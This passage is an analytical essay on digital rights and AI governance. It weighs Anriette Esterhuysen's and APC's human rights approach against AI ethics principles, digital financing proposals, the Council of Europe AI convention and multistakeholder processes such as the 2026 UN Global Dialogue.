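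In a chapter for GISWatch's 2019 edition, Paz Peña and Joana Varon wrote about a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, a poor province of Argentina. The provincial government developed it with Microsoft, using data on girls and young women that included their ethnicity, their disabilities and whether they had hot water at home. Peña and Varon questioned whether the predictions were accurate and whether anyone should make them at all. The second objection is more important, because a girl has a right to health care and education whatever the software predicts, and a better prediction would not provide either. The system could help only if the government used it to offer services that girls were free to refuse, and even then the government would need a good reason to collect such sensitive data.

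The UN's WSIS+20 review ended in December 2025 with an outcome document that calls for gender equality to be a core theme in all of the summit's areas of work. APC (2025) counted this as a victory for civil society. The commitment concerns how UN programmes should work, so a woman in the Western Cape could not base a claim on it.

### Can governance respect rights and still be unjust?

At the IGF in June 2025, Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, who was moderating the session with Pablo Hinojosa, asked whether there can be "rights-preserving, ethical governance frameworks that still produce unjust outcomes". She answered that one only has to look around the world to see that there can. IGF's *The Governance of New Technologies and its Implications on Human Rights* (2025) spells her name "Allison Gilwald".

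Gillwald called privacy, free expression and access to information "absolutely critical" but not sufficient. She estimated that about four billion people are offline, more than the usual figure of 2.6 billion, and discussions of digital rights often leave them out. They are also missing from the data that companies use to build advanced technologies, so those technologies may serve them badly later. Many others have formal rights but lack the money or skills to exercise them. Governments and activists tend to treat rights as belonging to individuals, while much of the injustice comes from who owns the data and the markets.

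A country could have an excellent data protection law, an independent regulator, and companies that ask for consent, keep data safe and pay their fines. The regulator might still find no violation when half the population is offline and most of the profit from everyone else's data goes abroad.

Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office replied that economic and social rights had been part of the system from the beginning, in a covenant as old as the one on civil and political rights. She accepted that governments had not fulfilled them as they should. Her reply answers much of the objection. If the half of the population that is offline cannot get schooling or health care because they are offline, the imaginary country respects only a few human rights. Gillwald also wanted to extend digital rights to economic and environmental ones, so she and Esterhuysen largely agree.

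But economic and social rights mostly guarantee that people have enough, and do much less about the gap between the richest and everyone else. A country could provide a clinic, a school and an affordable internet connection for every family while a handful of companies took nearly all the gains from new technology. Gillwald would probably consider that unjust, though some people would not, because she wants people to be able to take part in the digital economy on fairer terms.

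Another difficulty is that each state's duty depends on its own resources, so a heavily indebted state might do everything it can and still leave millions offline. The covenant mentions international assistance but does not say which country must pay or how much. Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, an Indian organisation, told the same session that the limited budgets of developing countries are "manufactured" by an exploitative world economy. Even if one rejects her explanation, a court that looked only at such a country's own budget would miss part of the problem.

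Gurumurthy also challenged the rule that people's offline rights must be protected online. The UN Human Rights Council adopted this rule in 2012, and Esterhuysen has called it a landmark. Gurumurthy thinks it is incomplete because technology also affects people who never use it. She described investors and food companies that hold data on farmland and climate, predict the price of wheat and bet on it. A small farmer may then face different prices without knowing why. Rules for commodity markets seem a better tool here than a claim that the farmer's right to an adequate standard of living is threatened, because it would be very hard to show which company had caused the loss or what it should have done differently.

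Rights that belong to whole peoples might fill some of these gaps. In 1986 the UN General Assembly declared a right to development, which peoples as well as individuals hold. The declaration is not a treaty. It can support a demand for a fairer share, but it does not set a tax rate or require anyone to pay. Ran Greenstein and Esterhuysen wrote the chapter on this right in the 2006 book *Human Rights in the Global Information Society*. A reviewer considered it one of the best chapters in the book and praised its links between development and human rights, but found the connection to digital technology forced. Heike Jensen wrote the book's chapter on women's human rights, which is sometimes wrongly included in lists of Esterhuysen's publications.

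Economic and social rights therefore answer Gillwald's objection where people lack basic services. Redistribution between companies and the public, or between rich and poor countries, also needs taxes, competition law and public funds. Human rights can help determine who should benefit first and what a government may not do to raise the money.

### Paying for access

Esterhuysen's recent work on finance points the same way. In 2025 she wrote an article with Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, and Valeria Betancourt, which APC published before the WSIS+20 review. They proposed a Task Force on Digital Financing, with a UN agency and a development bank as joint chairs and regional hubs in Africa, Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Arab world. It would:

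- map existing funding and find the gaps;
- develop new sources of money, such as development bonds and taxes on technology companies or digital transactions;
- track commitments and results in public, with independent evaluations;
- train local institutions to design projects that investors and donors will fund.

The money would pay for skills, local content and better policy-making as well as cables and masts. They argue for it on grounds of equity and inclusion, without mentioning human rights. This is compatible with her other work, since a state may need money before it can fulfil a right. But it does mean that the proposal identifies donors who "could" contribute (China, the Arab states, northern donors and foundations) and no duty bearers.

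Voluntary funding has a discouraging history. Esterhuysen reported in Alliance magazine that governments at the first WSIS meeting disagreed about a digital solidarity fund and a levy on people who buy technology in rich countries. The UN set up a task force, which included APC, to study the question. According to GISWatch's *Innovative financing mechanisms to bridge the digital divide*, the fund opened in 2005 without waiting for the task force's approval and depended on governments and companies that volunteered to introduce a 1% contribution. Komaitis, Betancourt and Esterhuysen say the earlier discussions led to no serious follow-through.

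Others wanted compulsory payments this time. In July 2025 the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, called for a digital development tax to make dominant technology companies help connect people who are still offline. *The road from WSIS to WSIS+20*, published by Bot Populi, goes further, describing such payments as reparations from the countries and companies that profited from "digital colonialism". A claim for reparations is better at identifying who should pay than a human rights claim, which can start from what a person lacks. But governments would first have to agree on who caused the harm.

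The outcome document offers much less. In paragraph 67, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) reproduces in *UNGIS Task Force on Strengthening Financial Mechanisms for Digital Development*, governments invite the UN agency to set up an "internal task force" with other UN bodies. The task force will assess the gaps, recommend improvements and monitor financial commitments, all "within existing resources". Esterhuysen welcomed the task force when she presented APC's statement in New York, but APC reports that she was disappointed that it would not be multistakeholder or explicitly include governments and financial institutions.

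The task force's membership partly meets Esterhuysen's objection. The ITU lists two people from the World Bank and two from the UN human rights office, but no government, regional development bank or civil society group. In June 2026, a financing session at the WSIS Forum, the UN's annual meeting on the summit's goals, still described the gap as "structural and long-standing", according to the WSIS Forum's *Sustainable financing for digital development* (2026). The task force must report to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in 2027 and may recommend a tax or a fund, which governments would have to create.

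## Human rights, ethics principles and voluntary commitments in AI governance

Esterhuysen has said little about AI, and mostly in passing. In 2024 she said that existing human rights law is enough, but she was answering a question from Greene about hate speech regulation. She referred to emerging technology, which presumably includes AI, but she did not mention AI.

In July 2025, Esterhuysen moderated a half-hour WSIS session on applying ethics and human rights to AI. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders TalkX* (2025), she mostly asked questions and commented briefly on the answers. After a Kenyan official described a "creative tension" between free expression and regulation, she said that "we don't have to abandon rights in order to respect rights", because rights frameworks help people balance rights that conflict. After a Cuban vice minister described his country's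 642 computer centres, she said that human-centred AI requires investment in human capacity. She also took up a Polish regulator's point that people who approach new technology only with fear will fail to use its potential.

Esterhuysen's comment about balancing is the most useful of these. Suppose someone uses AI to make a fake video of a politician. If the video is obvious satire, free expression probably matters more than the politician's feelings. If it shows the politician naked, the harm to her privacy is severe, and removing one video restricts speech very little. A platform that had promised only to use AI "for the benefit of society" would get no such guidance from that promise.

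Esterhuysen did not treat ethics and human rights as competing approaches in that session, and she does not seem to have argued publicly against AI ethics principles. APC's allies have made that argument, mainly the digital rights group Access Now and ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation that worked with APC on the 2019 edition of GISWatch.

### The case against ethics principles

AI ethics principles are statements of values, such as fairness and transparency, that usually have no legal force. Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, in GISWatch's *Radicalising the AI governance agenda* (2019), mention a survey of more than 32 influential sets of principles and guidelines. ARTICLE 19's *Governance with teeth* (2019) gives the fullest criticism of such principles and makes three main complaints.

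Ethics principles are vague because people have no shared understanding of what "ethics" requires, and companies often define it case by case. OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize “ethics” over human rights?* criticizes the European Commission's guidelines for the same vagueness, since fairness and transparency can mean different things in different cultures. Principles can also conflict, usually without any explanation of which one should take priority.

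Whoever writes ethics principles also chooses what to include. Industry was heavily represented in the group that wrote the European guidelines, and ARTICLE 19 reports that the group dropped some "non-negotiable" principles under industry pressure. India set up an AI task force with no members from civil society. A company that writes its own principles has even more freedom to decide what they cover.

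Finally, nobody can enforce ethics principles. Google published AI principles after its employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to improve the US military's drone targeting. ARTICLE 19 says that Google never disclosed how much the principles affected its work, and that its plan for a censored Chinese search engine violated them. The principles were still of some use, because Google dissolved a new ethics board within days when staff and the public objected to members whose views contradicted the principles. But this took a public scandal, which a person harmed by an obscure product can't count on.

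ARTICLE 19 also cites a study by McNamara and colleagues in which telling software engineers to consider a professional code of ethics had no observed effect on their work. This is decent evidence that a code alone changes little, though telling them to consider the Universal Declaration of Human Rights might have had just as little effect.

Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* calls the guidelines of 2018 "toothless" and compares them with the rush to govern AI after ChatGPT. Some critics go further and accuse companies of "ethics washing", or publishing principles to delay or avoid laws. A company's motives are hard to prove, but the criticism does not depend on them, because sincerity does not make an unenforceable promise any more useful to a victim.

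ARTICLE 19's position has a weakness, because its first demand of industry is itself for a voluntary commitment: that companies affirm their commitment to the UN Guiding Principles. According to Access Now, many of the largest AI developers have already done so. The Guiding Principles are more detailed than a typical ethics statement and require companies to investigate the harm they cause, but the human rights approach still needs national law to be enforceable against private companies.

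### An automated welfare decision

Suppose a welfare department buys software to look for fraud. The software suspends a claimant's payments whenever names in two databases do not match, without an official checking the case first. Clerks often misspell names in a minority language, so honest claimants who speak it lose their payments three times as often as other honest claimants. One woman who lost her payments this way now cannot pay her rent.

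The company that made the software has promised that its AI will be fair. It could call the software fair because it has no information about anyone's language and applies the same rule to everybody, while she could call it unfair because of whom it harms. Both are reasonable uses of the word, and the company decides which one it meant. She is not its customer, and it made the promise to nobody in particular, so she can complain but the company does not have to answer.

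The department owes her a duty under the right to non-discrimination, even if it buys its software from somebody else. The right also covers rules that look neutral but harm one group much more than others, unless there is a good justification. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but the department could compare identity numbers instead of names, or have an official check each mismatch before stopping payments. Either would harm fewer honest people, so the department would probably lose the case. A court could order it to restore her payments, pay what she missed and stop using the rule.

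In the European Union she would also have a claim under data protection law. ARTICLE 19 points out that this law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects, and lets them contest such decisions and ask for a human to intervene. Her position against the company would be weaker. The Guiding Principles expect the company to find and correct the problem, but national law determines whether she can sue.

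She would still have to find out that software made the decision, get figures on who loses payments, and pay a lawyer or find a free one. The department has the figures but may not want to release them, so transparency is important to a human rights case even though it is often listed as an ethics principle. Technical research on fairness can also help, because someone has to measure the difference between the two groups before a court can consider it. ARTICLE 19 accepts that human rights advocates should learn from this research.

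### What ethics can add

ARTICLE 19 also accepts that human rights are a minimum and that ethical principles can aim higher. Vidushi Marda, one of its lawyers, calls human rights a "minimum requirement" in GISWatch's *Introduction* (2019). If the welfare department corrected its software and satisfied every court, people could still ask the mostly ethical question of whether a decent government should search poor people's records more closely than rich people's tax returns.

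The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha has examined four criticisms of human rights as a basis for AI governance: that they are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract. Esterhuysen's movement used human rights against apartheid, which makes it hard to call them merely Western. The criticism about individualism is stronger, as Gillwald's objection about the ownership of data and markets suggests.

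The charge of narrowness is also partly right. The Universal Declaration, for example, has no article on the environment, and AI uses a lot of energy. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), whose members include APC, Access Now and ARTICLE 19, cited UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics when it wanted environmental impact assessments for AI, so these groups evidently find some ethics documents useful.

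Lane's *Clarifying human rights standards through artificial intelligence initiatives* finds that further clarification of human rights law on AI is "badly needed", most of all on the responsibilities of private businesses and on rights other than privacy and data protection. ARTICLE 19 describes human rights law as specific and detailed, which is truer when the law is applied to a government department that discriminates than to a company that develops a general-purpose model. Still, a court interpreting human rights law has earlier cases to work from, while a company interpreting its own fairness principle usually has none.

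Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, defends ethics as a way to bring more perspectives into AI governance. This is a good argument for discussing ethics with people whom governments left out of treaty negotiations, but the European and Indian examples suggest that an ethics process can exclude people just as easily. Ethics and human rights are also less opposed than some critics imply. According to Chatham House, respect for human rights comes first among the values in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. But the recommendation is not binding, so a victim could not rely on it alone.

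Yilma (2025) draws lessons for AI ethics from internet bills of rights. The comparison makes it hard for APC and its allies to dismiss an ethics text just because no court would apply it, since activists found APC's own Charter useful even though it has no legal force. But APC was making demands of governments and companies more powerful than itself. A company that writes AI principles is setting limits on its own conduct, and it has an obvious interest in making them lenient.

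### Does AI need new international rules?

Gurumurthy and Chami disagree fairly directly with Esterhuysen in a series that APC publishes. They call for a binding global framework on data and AI, and they support a proposed treaty on business and human rights, although they admit that the negotiations have made little progress. They argue that most developing countries lack the power to make Facebook submit to an audit of its algorithms, though the European Union may be able to. The United States and its allies have also used trade negotiations to try to stop countries from demanding source code as a condition of market access.

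In the welfare case, if the software came from a foreign company that refused to allow an inspection, the woman would still have her right, but the court might lack the evidence to apply it. A new international rule on disclosure would help her more than another statement that discrimination is wrong.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which countries outside Europe can also join, is a good test of Esterhuysen's view. It aims to make governments apply their existing duties to AI, with more specific requirements on matters such as risk assessment and remedies, and it does not create new human rights. This is quite close to the strengthening and adapting that she asked for, although it took a new treaty.

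The treaty also has large gaps. It exempts national security, and governments can choose whether to apply its obligations to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures. Access Now says that the treaty and the EU's AI Act have so many exceptions that they "make a mockery" of claims to protect rights. It also reports a complaint by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that negotiators ignored calls to avoid vague commitments that turn rights into general principles. If these criticisms are right, a treaty can have some of the same faults as an ethics code.

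These exemptions support Esterhuysen's caution about new rules. Under existing human rights law, a government that uses AI to spy on people for national security must still pass the three-part test. Joining the convention does not remove that duty, but officials might prefer to cite the newer, weaker text. However, the older treaties do not cover how to test an AI system before using it. By 2026 the Global Digital Rights Coalition, to which Access Now belongs, was recommending the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI's risks and impacts. It called the Council's work "one of the few explicitly rights-based regulations" in the field.

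Esterhuysen is probably right that AI does not require a new list of rights. Her claim is weaker if it means that governments need no new binding rules, because existing law does too little to make companies disclose how their systems work or check them before anyone is harmed.

### Who decides

Esterhuysen has said much more about who should make the rules than about what the rules for AI should be. At an IGF session in December 2024, transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #209 Multistakeholder Best Practices* (2024), she called collaboration between governments, companies, technical experts and civil society "kind of non-negotiable" in digital policy. Bruna Martins, a civil society member of the IGF's advisory group, gave a practical reason, saying that governments talk to business because money is involved, but that in many countries nothing makes them talk to civil society.

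Much of the discussion was about NETmundial+10's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines*, which came out of the 2024 conference where Greene interviewed Esterhuysen. The guidelines set out 12 steps for running an open process. In *The WSIS+20 Review*, Betancourt and Esterhuysen explain how some of these steps would change UN processes. They say a consultation is not a dialogue when groups take turns speaking for two minutes each and most governments are out of the room. Organisers should report how they used people's comments and give reasons for rejecting any. Under step 11, there should also be ways to carry out decisions and hold participants to their commitments.

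Esterhuysen told the IGF session that a good process takes a lot of time and money. She said many developing-country governments already feel weak in global negotiations, so they are more cautious about admitting companies and activists there than at home. She also warned against romanticising the original WSIS process, in which civil society groups had to agree on a common position before they could speak.

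A speaker from the peace-building group Search for Common Ground made the more basic objection that only lawsuits, threatened fines and extreme reputational damage seemed to make technology companies change. She said companies that had long known about harm to women and children waited for European regulation before acting. Martins replied that the IGF is not a regulator. Esterhuysen suggested that the real test of a multistakeholder process is whether it survives serious disagreement about regulation. This does not really answer the objection. A forum that makes no binding decisions may survive simply because companies have little to lose there.

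Martins gave a better example in Brazil's internet civil rights law and data protection act. Members of parliament brought different groups together to help write these laws, which are binding, unlike the São Paulo guidelines. ARTICLE 19 also found that civil society's concerns are easily diluted in multistakeholder discussions of AI ethics, so an open process does not necessarily prevent the faults the organisation criticised in ethics principles.

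The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Two months earlier, the Global Digital Rights Coalition had asked for:

- a standing agenda item on human rights and gender equality;
- recommendations on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that governments should prohibit because they cannot comply with human rights law;
- guidelines on how to investigate and reduce risks to human rights;
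- at least half of the speaking time for participants from outside government;
- reports on how the organisers had used each contribution.

The coalition also wanted less attention to hypothetical future risks and more to present harms, such as the exploitation of workers who label data. Access Now dismisses some of the feared dangers as "science fiction risks that will never materialize". That prediction is far too confident, and the human rights approach does not depend on it. States have a duty to protect people's lives from foreseeable threats, including threats that have not yet killed anyone. The coalition itself referred to the work of national AI safety institutes when it asked for red lines.

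According to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, participants in Geneva called for a shift from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, much as ARTICLE 19 had seven years earlier. They also stressed the need to safeguard human rights. Xinhua did not report any agreement on prohibited uses. APC's global programme director spoke at a plenary during the governments' part of the meeting, in a speech published as *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (Chima, 2026).

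The Dialogue is a place for discussion and cannot bind governments or companies, so even an agreed list of red lines would have been only advice. 王 and 陈 (2026) report in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* that a second meeting will take place in New York in May 2027. The coalition proposed using the IGF's December 2026 meeting to evaluate the first Dialogue and prepare for the second.
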